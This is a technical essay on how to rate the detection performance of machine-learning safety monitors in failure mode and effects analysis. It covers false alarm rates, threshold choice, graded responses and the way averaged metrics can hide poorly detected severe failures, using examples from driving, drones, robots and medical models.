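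The unit of counting also matters, because a monitor with a false alarm rate of 5% per video frame raises far more false alarms than one with a rate of 5% per robot run. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) defines the false alarm risk as the probability that a safe sequence triggers an alarm at any step. By that definition, even a low rate per frame becomes a high rate per journey. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, a rate of 6% per frame would produce at least one false alarm in 46% of one-second stretches and 99.8% of ten-second stretches. To average one false alarm an hour, the monitor would need a rate of about 0.003% per frame, roughly 2,000 times lower.

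### Filtering over time

Engineers can reduce false alarms by having the system wait for several alarms before it responds. The table applies four such rules to the pedestrian monitor. It assumes that every hazard lasts five frames, that the monitor catches 70% of hazardous frames, and that misses and false alarms are independent. Each frame that meets a rule when no hazard is present counts as one needless response.

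| The system responds after | Needless responses per hour | Hazards missed | Rank | Earliest response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 2,052 | 0.24% | 3 | First frame |
| Two alarms in a row | 123 | 14.1% | 8 | Second frame |
| Three alarms in five frames | 67 | 16.3% | 9 | Third frame |
| Three alarms in a row | 7 | 45.1% | 10 | Third frame |

Waiting for three alarms in a row removes more than 99% of the needless responses but worsens the detection rank from 3 to 10. In practice the filter would probably remove fewer, because false alarms persist for the same reasons that misses do. If the same shadow causes a false alarm in five consecutive frames, the car will still respond. If all false alarms came in groups of five, the car would respond needlessly about 410 times an hour.

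A longer window can reduce both kinds of error. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) analyses an aircraft system that warns the crew when they taxi towards a No Entry sign. The system confirms a sign once its network finds it in at least 6 of 12 images. Applied to the pedestrian monitor, again assuming independence, this rule would raise a false alarm about once an hour and miss 3.9% of hazards that last 12 frames, which gives a rank of 6.

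The window must also fit within the time available. In the earlier invented case, a collision followed after 2 seconds and the response took 1.2 seconds, leaving 0.8 seconds, or about eight frames, for detection. The monitor would reach six alarms within eight frames in only 55% of hazards, so the rank would be 10.

Simulations suggest that even a short wait before braking would prevent some false alarms. In the highway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a phantom obstacle inserted into the laser data triggered emergency braking in 41.8% of runs. In 72.6% of those runs, the obstacle lasted less than 0.3 seconds, so a controller that waited 0.3 seconds would not have braked for it.

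A monitor can also add up evidence instead of counting alarms. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) tests whether a learned safety condition still holds while a system runs. The alarm sounds when the evidence against the condition reaches a threshold. The threshold's final value is ln(1/α), where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm, so it is 3.0 for an α of 5% and 4.6 for 1%. Designers can start the threshold below its final value to catch early problems sooner, or above it to avoid early false alarms. As with the robot monitors that calibrate on successful runs, the guarantee covers false alarms but not misses.

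### How drivers and traffic react

Drivers who experience needless braking may stop using the system. In interviews for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), one Tesla user said the car had slowed from about 80 to 40 miles per hour in perfect weather, with other cars close behind, and did not use the system for about a month afterward. Another reported feeling anxious after such braking and turning Autopilot off immediately. A monitor detects nothing while the system is off, so frequent false alarms can cancel the detection gained by setting a low threshold. Such interviews cannot measure how many drivers react this way or how many false alarms it takes.

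A single false alarm often does little harm to trust. *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019) recorded 151 false alarms. Trust fell within ten seconds after 25.2% of them and rose after 18.5%. *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023) cites earlier studies in which missed hazards also damaged trust, so a team cannot protect trust simply by raising the threshold.

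The danger to other traffic is harder to judge. In the simulations with phantom obstacles, the phantoms themselves caused no collisions. But in 38.7% of the runs with false braking, the time gap between vehicles fell below 1.2 seconds right afterwards, which leaves the following driver little time to react. In 2022, the US regulator opened an evaluation of 695,000 Teslas over unexpected braking on real roads. According to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026), it closed the evaluation because the demonstrated hazard was low. This is somewhat reassuring about occasional braking in cars with an attentive driver, but it is little evidence about the safety of a car that brakes hundreds of times an hour.

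### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three metrics that put the benefits and costs of a monitor side by side. For each input, one score describes how safe the future course of events is, and another describes how much of its mission the system completes. Averaged over all inputs, the metrics are:

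safety gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it,

residual hazard = safety with a perfect network − safety with the monitor,

availability cost = mission progress without the monitor − mission progress with it.

In the simplest version, an undetected error scores 0 for safety, a false alarm scores 0 for mission progress, and everything else scores 1. Safety gain is then the share of all outputs that are wrong and raise an alarm, residual hazard is the share that are wrong and raise none, and availability cost is the share that are right but raise an alarm. For the pedestrian monitor, safety gain is 952 / 20,000 = 0.0476, residual hazard is 48 / 20,000 = 0.0024, and availability cost is 1,140 / 20,000 = 0.057.

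Guerin and colleagues also relate these metrics to ordinary rates. Safety gain divided by the network's error rate is recall, and residual hazard divided by the error rate is the miss rate. Availability cost divided by the network's accuracy is the false alarm rate. Residual hazard in this version is the same quantity as generalized risk, so it must be divided by the error rate before it goes into the D column.

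The scores can also describe what happens to the whole system, which can give very different results. Guerin and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator, using a scene in which a pedestrian steps out from between parked cars as a car drives along a city street. An emergency brake stops the car when its network detects a pedestrian in a critical area ahead. The monitor also stops the car if the image has too little contrast or if detected objects appear implausibly from one frame to the next. They ran the scene 53 times with disturbances such as smoke, sun flare and noise.

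The monitor had a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065 when it was scored by detected errors. These values correspond to a recall of 76% and a false alarm rate of 8.6%. When it was scored by accidents instead, it prevented only half of them and had an availability cost of 0.80.

The loss of availability rose so much because the car never drove on after an emergency stop, so a false alarm on one frame lost all the remaining frames. Each run lasted 220 frames, so a needless stop at frame 44 of an otherwise uninterrupted run loses 80% of it. A car that resumed driving after a second or two would lose far less. But the simulated car also stopped instantly, which makes the monitor look better at preventing accidents than it would be with real brakes. Accidents occurred in 15% of the runs, or about eight, and half of these, roughly four, were prevented.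 The experiment shows convincingly that a small loss of availability per frame can become a large one per journey, but its exact figures depend on these simplifications.

In another experiment, rejecting a correct output was dangerous. A drone that has lost its position must find somewhere to land in a city. A network looks for areas free of roads and buildings, and the monitor rechecks these candidates at full resolution. If the monitor rejects every candidate, the drone stops its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is.

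The monitor had a safety gain of 0.805 and a residual hazard of 0.195 when scored by how many unsafe candidate landing sites it rejected. Guerin and colleagues then compared the sites the drone chose with and without the monitor. By this measure, the safety gain was only 0.108 and the residual hazard was 0.212, so the monitor removed about a third of the hazard, compared with four fifths by the first measure. In some images it made the landing more dangerous because it rejected a good site when there was no other safe option. Availability cost played no role because an emergency landing has no mission to complete.

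| Test | Scored by | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented pedestrian monitor | Errors | 0.048 | 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Simulated pedestrian (Guerin and colleagues) | Errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Simulated pedestrian (Guerin and colleagues) | Accidents | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone landing (Guerin and colleagues) | Unsafe candidates | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not applicable |
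| Drone landing (Guerin and colleagues) | Chosen landing site | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not applicable |

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) also found a high availability cost using these metrics in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. They combined three monitors for a network that finds runways in images from a landing aircraft. One checks that the aircraft is within the planned approach, another looks for unusual image properties such as brightness, and the third examines the network's internal activations. The network was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 images. The activation monitor alone caught 20% of these errors at an availability cost of 0.066. All three together caught 48% at an availability cost of 0.311, which is more than three false alarms for every error caught. Dario and colleagues conclude that this availability is too low for safety-critical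 use. The detection rank would be 10 for both the activation monitor alone and the three combined.

Salvi and colleagues applied the metrics to driving images and counted only misses that could lead to a collision with a stopped car. A neural network used as a monitor caught about 85% of them, but with an availability cost of 0.77. Their own monitor had an availability cost of only 0.03 but caught none. The test probably contained only about a dozen such misses, so neither result is precise. Salvi and colleagues describe their monitor's residual hazard as comparable to the other monitors', but its safety gain of zero would give it a detection rank of 10. Safety gain and residual hazard should add up to the same total for every monitor on the same data. In the published results they do not, so close comparisons between monitors are unreliable.

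### Choosing a threshold by cost

Decision theory offers a direct answer to the choice of threshold, which is to minimise the expected cost. Let *p* be the network's error rate, *C*ₘ the cost of a missed failure and *C*ₐ the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per frame is

*p* × miss rate × *C*ₘ + (1 − *p*) × false alarm rate × *C*ₐ.

Lowering the threshold slightly raises recall by a small amount and the false alarm rate by another. The change saves *p* × *C*ₘ times the rise in recall and costs (1 − *p*) × *C*ₐ times the rise in the false alarm rate. It is worth making until the two amounts are equal. At that point the slope of the ROC curve, which plots recall against the false alarm rate, is

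slope = (1 − *p*) / *p* × *C*ₐ / *C*ₘ.

In the invented example, (1 − *p*) / *p* is 0.95 / 0.05 = 19, so the best slope is 19 times the cost of a false alarm divided by the cost of a miss. ROC curves are usually steep on the left and flatten towards the right. If a miss costs more, the best threshold therefore moves to a flatter part of the curve, where there are more true alarms and more false alarms.

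The example gives only one point on the monitor's curve, so calculating the rest requires an assumption about its shape. Suppose the scores for failures and for correct outputs each follow a normal distribution, with the same standard deviation.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best slope | False alarm rate | False alarms per hour | Miss rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.9 | 3.5% | 1,200 | 7.9% | 7 |
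| 23 | 0.84 | 6.0% | 2,050 | 4.8% | 6 |
| 100 | 0.19 | 13.7% | 4,700 | 1.7% | 5 |
| 1,000 | 0.019 | 35.3% | 12,100 | 0.23% | 3 |

The developers' threshold is the best one only if a missed failure is about 23 times as bad as a false alarm. That ratio seems low if a miss can mean running over a pedestrian and a false alarm means a jolt. It may be reasonable if most misses are harmless position errors and every false alarm means an emergency stop on a motorway. The calculation can't show which ratio is right, but to use it, the developers have to state how much worse they consider a miss than a false alarm.

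A popular way to choose the threshold is to maximize balanced accuracy, the mean of recall and the share of correct outputs that raise no alarm. This selects the point where the slope is 1, which implicitly sets how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. In the example, it treats a miss as 19 times as bad. For a network that is wrong on 0.1% of frames, it would treat a miss as 999 times as bad, although the consequences for a pedestrian are the same. The main metric in *ReAP* gives more credit for earlier alarms but still weights failed and successful runs equally, so it sets this ratio in much the same way.

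Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, apply cost analysis to robots that follow written instructions. They assume that an alarm stops the robot and resets the task, and they measure all costs in resets. A monitor is worth having only if its false alarm rate is below a break-even value. In simplified form, with *p* as the share of runs that fail, this is

break-even false alarm rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × saving per failure / cost per false alarm.

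In one set of simulated tasks, 13.7% of runs failed, so *p* / (1 − *p*) was 0.159. The simplest monitor raised an alarm when the robot's arm had stopped making progress. It caught 87.9% of failures, on average 87 steps before the time limit, which saved 0.079 resets per failure. A false alarm wasted 1.24 resets, because the robot had to abandon a run that would have succeeded and start another. The break-even false-alarm rate was therefore 0.159 × 0.079 / 1.24, or about 1%.

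The researchers set the progress monitor's threshold to give false alarms on 5% of successful runs, but on new runs the rate was 7.25%, so using the monitor was worse than never intervening. In the two main sets of tasks, even a detector that recognised every failure at the first step would have to keep false alarms to between 2.0% and 3.3% of successful runs to do no worse than never intervening. A plain timer that stopped each run at step 168 did better than the monitor and was about as good as never intervening.

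Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose the lowest-cost threshold for each of eight combinations of monitor and response, but five of those thresholds produced no alarms on new runs. In an FMEA, a monitor that raises no alarms would get a detection rating (D) of 10.

The result does not carry over directly to cars. Every failure in these tests was a robot running out of time, so a miss only wasted some seconds. The pedestrian monitor raises 1.2 false alarms for every failure it catches, so it is better than no monitor if a miss does more than 1.2 times as much harm as a false alarm. But the robot tests show that a false alarm rate that looks low can be several times too high once someone adds up the harm from false alarms and misses.

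### Choosing a threshold by requirement

Safety engineers usually decide first how many failures may go unhandled, then derive the allowed miss rate from that, and only then look at the false alarms. In Pai's calculation for the No Entry signs, for example, an earlier safety analysis allowed a probability of 4 in 10,000 per flight that the system fails to confirm a sign. An aircraft meets two signs per flight on average, so Pai halves the allowance to 2 in 10,000 per sign. Under the 6-of-12 rule, the system fails to confirm a sign if the network misses it in at least seven of the twelve images. If misses are independent, the probability of this stays within the allowance as long as the network misses the sign in no more than 12.4% of images. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin.

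A miss rate of 10% per image would give a rank of 7, but under the same assumption only about 0.005% of signs would go unconfirmed, which would give a rank of 1. The formula can help set a requirement, but Pai acknowledges that consecutive images are not independent, so developers must check it on real image sequences. Pai also leaves false detections for future work and warns that the requirements are too optimistic if they ignore them.

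Suppose the hazard requires a rank of 4 for the pedestrian monitor, and so a miss rate of at most 1%. On the assumed curve, the threshold that meets this limit gives a false alarm rate of 18.6%, or about 6,360 false alarms an hour. The team must then decide whether filtering and a milder response could make that tolerable. If not, the team should improve the monitor or the network, or limit where the car may drive, before considering a worse rank.

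Starting with the requirement makes most sense when a miss can kill someone. Nobody has to put a price on a pedestrian's life, and the miss rate does not depend on how annoying the alarms are. It also keeps detection separate from occurrence, whereas cost minimisation mixes them because the best slope depends on the error rate. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and the developers halve the network's error rate to 2.5%. The factor of 19 becomes 39, the best threshold rises, and the miss rate goes from 1.7% to 2.9%, so improving the network worsens the detection rank from 5 to 6. The choice is still rational because fewer silent failures occur overall, but it is awkward for a worksheet that rates O and D separately.

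The argument for choosing the threshold by cost is that false alarms can hurt people too. In the drone experiment, a stricter monitor could force a landing in a worse place, and a fixed limit on the miss rate doesn't account for that harm. A fixed limit can also allow too many misses. The threshold for a rank of 4 would minimise cost only if a miss were about 190 times as bad as a false alarm. A team that believes a miss is 1,000 times as bad should accept more false alarms than that threshold produces.

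For severe failure modes, the team should start from the required miss rate and use cost as a check. It chooses the highest threshold that still meets that rate, with some margin for uncertain measurements and for drift after deployment. It then works out how many false alarms it would be accepting to prevent each miss, and whether anyone would defend that trade-off. For failure modes that cause only inconvenience, minimising cost makes more sense, because a miss and a false alarm are similar enough to compare.

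Developers who calibrate robot monitors on successful runs use neither method. They set only the permitted false alarm rate, without considering the hazard or the cost of stopping. *ReAP*, for example, averages its results over permitted rates from 5% to 25%. Calibrating this way is convenient because successful runs are easier to collect than failures.

### Graded responses

A system with only one threshold has to trigger gentle and drastic responses at the same score. With several thresholds, the car can slow down at a moderately high score and brake hard only at a very high one. The harm from a false alarm depends on the response, so each response has its own best slope. The threshold for slowing down can be low because slowing down unnecessarily does little harm, but emergency braking needs a high threshold because a false alarm there does much more.

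The following designs use the same assumed curve. At the low threshold, the monitor catches 99% of failures and raises false alarms on 18.6% of correct frames. At the high threshold, it catches 55% of failures and raises false alarms on 0.1%. Hard braking always prevents the harm, while slowing down alone prevents it in 80% of cases. Filtering would reduce needless responses in all three designs.

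| Design | Failures not handled | Rank | Needless hard braking per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hard at the low threshold | 1% | 4 | 6,360 |
| Brake hard at the high threshold | 45% | 10 | 34 |
| Slow down at the low threshold, brake hard at the high one | 9.8% | 7 | 34 |

The graded design brakes hard as rarely as the cautious design, and its rank is three places better. It does not reach rank 4 because some failures get only the weaker response. It also slows the car on more than 18% of correct frames, so journeys would be slow. A fallback that hardly affects the journey, such as switching to a second perception method, would suit the low threshold better.

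There is some evidence that milder responses reduce the cost of false alarms. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues replaced the full reset with a short recovery routine in which the robot pauses, sometimes lowers and releases what it is holding, moves its arm back and continues. With the same alarms, the extra cost compared with never intervening fell by a factor of 3.1 to 13.4. Even with this routine, no monitor was clearly better than never intervening on the two main sets of tasks.

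The routine's effect on rescue was also mixed. With one robot model, half of the 66 failed runs contained a point from which the routine gave the robot a good chance of success. Only 14 of the 66 contained such a point if the robot carried on without the routine. With a deliberately weakened version of the model, the routine made recovery less likely. A team therefore has to test each response on the failures that will trigger it.

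### False alarms as a failure mode

A detector that always raises an alarm has a miss rate of zero. If the response is fast and reliable, it gets a D of 1, the best rank. Dario and colleagues tested a monitor for unusual image properties on blurred runway images. At the medium level of blur, it rejected every image, although the network was right on 57.9% of them. The monitor therefore missed no errors and would get a D of 1 on those images. They consider such caution acceptable because images like these are rare in practice, but nobody could tell from the rank alone that the system had stopped working.

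Because D does not account for false alarms, a needless stop needs its own row in the FMEA. Pai draws a similar distinction in the safety analysis of the aircraft warning system, where a faulty alert can be either missing or inadvertent. The earlier analysis had treated only an inadvertent alert as an alert malfunction and had counted a missing alert as a loss of the whole function.

| | Overlooked pedestrian | Needless emergency stop |
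|---|---|---|
| Failure | The network overlooks a pedestrian in the car's path | The monitor raises a false alarm and the car brakes hard |
| S ranks | Injury to the pedestrian | Injury in a collision from behind, or to passengers |
| O ranks | How often the network overlooks a pedestrian | How often the car brakes without cause, after filtering |
| D ranks | How likely the system is not to detect and handle the error in time | How likely it is that nothing cancels the braking in time |

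The monitor cannot improve D in the row for needless stops, because the failure is its own false alarm. Something independent has to detect the mistake, such as a second sensor that shows a clear road or a driver who presses the accelerator. Severity depends on the response and the surroundings. A full stop on a motorway should get a higher S than a brief slowdown in a car park. For the drone, rejecting the only safe landing site could be as severe as accepting a dangerous one.

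Both rows must use the same threshold. Otherwise a team could take the miss rate from a sensitive setting and the number of needless stops from a less sensitive one, and the ratings would describe a combination that the monitor can't achieve at any single threshold. With the same threshold, a detector that always raises an alarm still gets a D of 1 for overlooked pedestrians, but it gets an O of 10 for needless stops.

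## Why can a good overall score hide poor detection of the worst failures?

At the developers' threshold, the pedestrian monitor misses 48 of 1,000 failures, which gives a rank of 6. But in 30 of those 48 frames, the network overlooks a pedestrian in the car's path. Ranked separately, the two failure modes are five places apart:

| Failures | Number | Missed | Miss rate | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
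| Severe | 100 | 30 | 30% | 10 |
| Moderate | 900 | 18 | 2% | 5 |
| All | 1,000 | 48 | 4.8% | 6 |

### Recall as an average

Like diagnostic coverage, overall recall is a weighted average over failure modes, here 0.1 × 70% + 0.9 × 98% = 95.2%. The miss rate averages in the same way:

overall miss rate = share of mode 1 × its miss rate + share of mode 2 × its miss rate + …

No term can be negative, so the miss rate of one mode can be as high as the overall miss rate divided by that mode's share. For the severe failures, the limit is 4.8% / 10% = 48%. If severe failures made up less than 4.8% of all failures, the monitor could miss all of them and still have an overall miss rate of 4.8%.

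A developer who compares monitors by overall recall can therefore pick the wrong one. Suppose a second monitor catches 60 of the severe failures and 897 of the moderate ones. Its overall miss rate is lower, at 4.3%, but it misses ten more severe failures.

The overall miss rate also shifts when only the network changes. If retraining the network removed 700 of the moderate failures and the monitor kept its recall for each failure mode, the monitor would miss 34 of the remaining 300 failures. The overall miss rate would rise to 11.3% and the overall rank from 6 to 8, although neither row's rank would change.

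Guerin and colleagues' metrics, safety gain and residual hazard, also combine failures of different severity if each failure counts the same. For example, Dario and colleagues count a runway detection as wrong when its overlap with the true runway is below 70%. With equal weighting, a box that is slightly too large and a box in the wrong place then add the same amount to the residual hazard.

### AUROC as an average

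AUROC is an average as well, provided that every failure mode shares the same correct outputs. It compares a random failure with a random correct output, and one can draw that failure in two steps, first choosing a mode with a probability equal to its share of failures, then choosing a failure from that mode. The correct output comes from the same set whichever mode came up, so adding the cases gives

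AUROC = share of mode 1 × AUROC of mode 1 + share of mode 2 × AUROC of mode 2 + …

In the small ROC example, three failures scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the AUROC was 0.867. Suppose the failure at 0.3 is severe and the other two are moderate. The severe failure scores higher than three of the five correct outputs, so the AUROC for severe failures is 0.6. The moderate failures score higher than all five, so their AUROC is 1. The overall AUROC is the average of the two, weighted by the number of failures, which is 1/3 × 0.6 + 2/3 × 1 = 0.867.

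The same happens in the pedestrian example. If the scores of severe failures, moderate failures and correct outputs each follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the known recalls and the false alarm rate of 6% imply an AUROC of 0.929 for severe failures and 0.995 for moderate ones. The overall AUROC is then 0.988, even though the monitor misses 30% of the severe failures.

The formula does not hold if each group has its own correct outputs, as day and night do. Suppose a failure scores 0.5 by day and 0.9 at night, while a correct frame scores 0.1 by day and 0.6 at night. The AUROC is 1 within each group but 0.75 when they are pooled, because the daytime failure scores lower than the correct frame at night. A pooled AUROC can therefore also understate how well a monitor works in each condition. False alarms vary between groups too. Rabanser and Papernot warn that systems that reject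 uncertain cases may reject them more often for some groups of people, a risk that other researchers had observed in 2021.

### Why severe failures can be harder to detect

These averages do harm mainly when monitors catch severe failures less often than mild ones, and there are several reasons to expect this to happen often.

Yatbaz and colleagues point out that a misplaced detection comes with a confidence value, whereas an object the network misses may produce no candidate detection, and so no confidence value. Their confidence baseline, which used the highest detection score in each scan, did worse than chance. They suggest this is because scans with a missed object tend to contain more objects, and so are more likely to contain one that the network detects with high confidence. Averaging the confidence over four scans did not help.

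Models make other errors with high confidence. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four open language models trivia and science questions. They called an error self-consistent if 15 more answers to the same question all had the same meaning as the first. They then tested error detectors separately on self-consistent and inconsistent errors, with equal numbers of each. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector that measures how much repeated answers differ had an AUROC of 0.88 on inconsistent errors and 0.46 on self-consistent ones. If a fifth of the errors were self-consistent and both kinds were compared with the same correct answers, the overall AUROC would still be a respectable 0.80.

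That drop partly results from the test's design, because the researchers selected the self-consistent errors for having answers that do not differ. A detector that reads the model's internal activations provides better evidence, because it does not compare answers. Its AUROC was also lower on self-consistent errors, by 0.06 to 0.14 when the training and test questions came from the same dataset. Tan and colleagues also found that larger models make fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, so a larger share of their errors is of the kind that detectors tend to miss.

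Rare classes cause a similar problem. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, studied models that predict 25 conditions in intensive care patients from health records and chest X-rays. For "other upper respiratory disease", one model's probabilities differed from the outcomes by 0.7 percentage points on average over all patients, but by 92 points among the patients who had the disease, because it gave them a probability of about 8%. This does not prove that the model was badly calibrated, since 8% may be a sensible estimate for a rare disease. But a monitor that flags uncertain predictions would miss these cases, because such a low probability counts as a confident "no".

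Monitors that look for unfamiliar inputs have a different weakness, because a network can miss people in ordinary pictures. *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested this with an object detector on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the images. Three monitors for unfamiliar inputs, each set to a 5% false alarm rate, raised this only slightly, to between 65.1% and 65.5%, among the images they accepted. The paper's own monitor, trained to predict missed people, raised it to 84.5%. Its advantage was smaller on unusual images, and two of the monitors for unfamiliar inputs did better on sketches. The monitors' percentages measure the share of people the detector found in accepted images, not the share of failures the monitor caught (its recall), so they do not convert directly to a rank.

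*Not Just How Much, But Where* tests a network that sorts photographs of the retina into four grades of diabetic eye disease, the upper two of which require treatment. The network's average uncertainty was 0.024 when it mistook the worst grade for a healthy eye and 0.027 when it mistook the worst grade for the one just below. A monitor that relies on this uncertainty can therefore barely distinguish a catastrophic error from a mild one. At 80% coverage, the network classified as safe 33.9% of the accepted patients who needed treatment. With a score that measures uncertainty about the two dangerous grades alone, the figure fell to 30.2%. However, averaged over all coverages, this score lost nearly all its advantage when the researchers estimated uncertainty by a different method.

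Detection also varies with the type of error. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) found this in a system that answers questions by querying a database. The researchers planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, 60 of each kind, and counted how many of the resulting wrong answers the system withheld from the user based on the confidence score.

| Errors | Share withheld | Miss rate | Rank |
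|---|---|---|---|
| Four kinds covered by fixed rules | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Wrong time window | 91.4% | 8.6% | 7 |
| Wrong aggregate, such as a sum instead of an average | 70.3% | 29.7% | 10 |
| Real errors that the system made by itself | 43.7% | 56.3% | 10 |

The figures for the time window and the aggregate exclude answers that the system would have withheld even without the planted error. The last row matters most for an FMEA. The planted errors were the ones on the developers' checklist, and the system withheld at least 70% of the answers with each kind, but it withheld fewer than half of the answers with real errors. A team that tests a monitor only on failures it has thought of is likely to choose a detection rank that is too favorable.

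### When larger errors are easier to notice

Huq and colleagues describe the opposite pattern in radiotherapy. In their hypothetical example, as an error such as a wrong dose grows, it becomes more severe but also rarer and easier to notice. For instance, the worse a treatment plan covers a tumour, the more likely someone is to see the problem. Errors of middling size then carry the greatest risk. Huq and colleagues acknowledge that they had little hard data on these relationships and recommend research to obtain it.

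The example assumes that whoever checks the plan can see how large the error is. This is true of a treatment plan on a screen, but when a system overlooks a pedestrian, its output looks exactly as it would for an empty road.

Some experiments support the radiotherapy pattern. *MedHallu* (2025), a benchmark of 10,000 medical questions with false answers, found that language models had the most trouble detecting the false answers closest to the truth. But an answer that is close to the truth can still be dangerous, since a prescription with one wrong digit may kill the patient.

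*Instance-Level Costs for Nuanced Classifier Evaluation* (2026) gives each example its own cost of error. On all five datasets, the cost-weighted error generally fell as the classifiers rejected more low-confidence predictions, so confidence helps filter out costly errors. But because the cost-weighted error is also an average, it can fall while a few very costly errors remain among the accepted predictions.

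Yatbaz and colleagues report a contrary result. They tightened the limit on how far a detection could be from the true object before it counted as a miss, from 4 metres to 1. AUROC rose as the limit became stricter, but the false alarm rate at 95% recall hardly changed. One explanation is that the milder failures added by a stricter limit are easier to detect and raise the average, while the failures that are hardest to detect still determine how many false alarms it takes to reach 95% recall. However, a stricter limit also removes frames from the correct outputs, which confounds the comparison.

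The evidence does not support a general rule in either direction, so a team has to measure the miss rate at each severity level for its own network.

### Defining failure modes for a network

One objection is that a network's errors do not divide neatly into failure modes. A pedestrian may be half inside the car's path, or the network may estimate a pedestrian's position so badly that the detection amounts to a miss.

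A team that defines failure modes by their outcome does not have to start from nothing, though. The handbook of AIAG and VDA lists seven ways in which a function can fail. Campean, Yildirim and colleagues (2024), in *Extending the function failure modes taxonomy for intelligent systems*, adapted this list to systems that contain AI. They argue that two of the seven, degraded and exceeding function, do not apply when the output is a category, because a category is simply right or wrong. They also add an eighth, a function that comes too early. Most of the list carries over easily to the pedestrian network:

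| Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| No function | The network overlooks a pedestrian during the whole approach |
| Intermittent function | It loses the pedestrian in some frames |
| Partial function | It detects the pedestrian in the wrong position |
| Delayed function | It first detects the pedestrian when braking can no longer prevent a collision |
| Unintended function | It reports a pedestrian on an empty road |

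The team then has to account for the hazard, because the same error can be harmless in one place and fatal in another. Salvi and colleagues count a missed car as hazardous only if it is inside a marked region ahead of the vehicle. Yatbaz and colleagues likewise use a corridor that extends 5.5 metres to each side. However, their labels do not distinguish an object the network missed entirely from one it misplaced by more than 3 metres, so their results cannot be used to rank the two separately.

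Data can reveal failure modes that nobody listed. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) searched for groups of chest X-rays on which a classifier for enlarged hearts behaves differently. Accuracy in these groups ranged from 61% to 92%, partly because enlarged hearts were more common in some groups. The gaps were larger than those between groups defined by recorded information about the patient or image. In one group, the classifier had a failure mode specific enough for its own FMEA row. It recognised 98.4% of the enlarged hearts but only 1.7% of the normal ones, so it called nearly every heart enlarged.

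People can also agree fairly well on how severe an error is. In *ERRORQUAKE* (2026), three raters scored 519 language model answers on a nine-level severity scale, and the reliability of their average was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. The type of error changed with severity: failures to retrieve a fact made up 71% of mild errors, while invented content was the most common type of severe error, at 39%. A monitor that is good at spotting retrieval failures could therefore score well overall but detect severe errors poorly.

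Agreement figures are also averages, so they need a close look. *HalluCXR* (2026) uses a language model to judge errors in descriptions of chest X-rays. The judge's severity ratings were within one level of the human ratings in 97.1% of cases, but the scale has only three levels. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.907 on 210 descriptions, yet the judge reported errors in 34 of the 38 descriptions that people considered correct. A team using such a judge to label test data would count many correct outputs as failures.

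Disagreement about borderline cases matters only if it changes a rank, which is easy to check. In the pedestrian example, reviewers would have to move 50 detected failures from moderate to severe before the severe miss rate fell to 30 / 150 = 20% and the rank improved from 10 to 9. The moderate rank of 5 is much more sensitive, because moving one detected failure to the severe group would raise the moderate miss rate just above 2% and change the rank to 6.

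A written rule should assign every failure to exactly one mode, the most severe if several fit. A row for other failures keeps unexpected errors in the count. Very narrow modes would each contain too few recorded failures to support a rank.

### Separate ranks and thresholds

Once the modes are defined, each gets its own row and detection rank. If two modes have to share a row, the team should enter the worse detection rank. The row already takes its severity from the worst effect, so an average detection rank would combine the severity of an overlooked pedestrian with the detectability of a wrong position. The worse rank avoids this mismatch, but the shared row's occurrence rating covers all 1,000 failures, so the row treats every one as severe and hard to detect. Separate rows are therefore more accurate.

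Separate ranks can also show that the threshold is wrong. The following table is based on the same assumption as the AUROC calculation, that scores are normally distributed.

| False alarm rate | Severe failures missed | Rank | Moderate failures missed | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (developers' threshold) | 30% | 10 | 2% | 5 |
| 18.6% | 11.8% | 8 | 0.33% | 3 |
| 33% | 5% | 6 | 0.08% | 2 |
| 60% | 1% | 4 | 0.006% | 1 |

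When all failures shared one assumed curve, a false alarm rate of 18.6% was enough for a detection rank of 4. For severe failures alone, the same rate gives a worse rank of 8, and reaching a 4 would require false alarms on 60% of correct frames.

Using a second, lower threshold only in some situations can reduce the number of false alarms. The system cannot identify which failure mode it is facing, so the choice of threshold must depend on something observable, such as a pedestrian crossing on the map. Suppose that 10% of correct frames and 80% of severe failures occur near crossings. If the monitor uses the threshold with 60% false alarms there and the developers' threshold elsewhere, the overall false alarm rate is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 6% = 11.4%. The severe miss rate is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%, which gives a rank of 7. This is three places better than with the developers' threshold alone,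 with fewer than twice as many false alarms.

Another option is a separate monitor for the severe mode, such as the one Zimmermann and colleagues trained on missed people. A second source of evidence may also help detect confident errors. When Tan and colleagues added the internal activations of another language model to their detector, its AUROC on self-consistent errors rose by 0.01 to 0.08 in tests on familiar datasets. The two models often fail on different questions. A larger model from another developer made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where one model made self-consistent errors.

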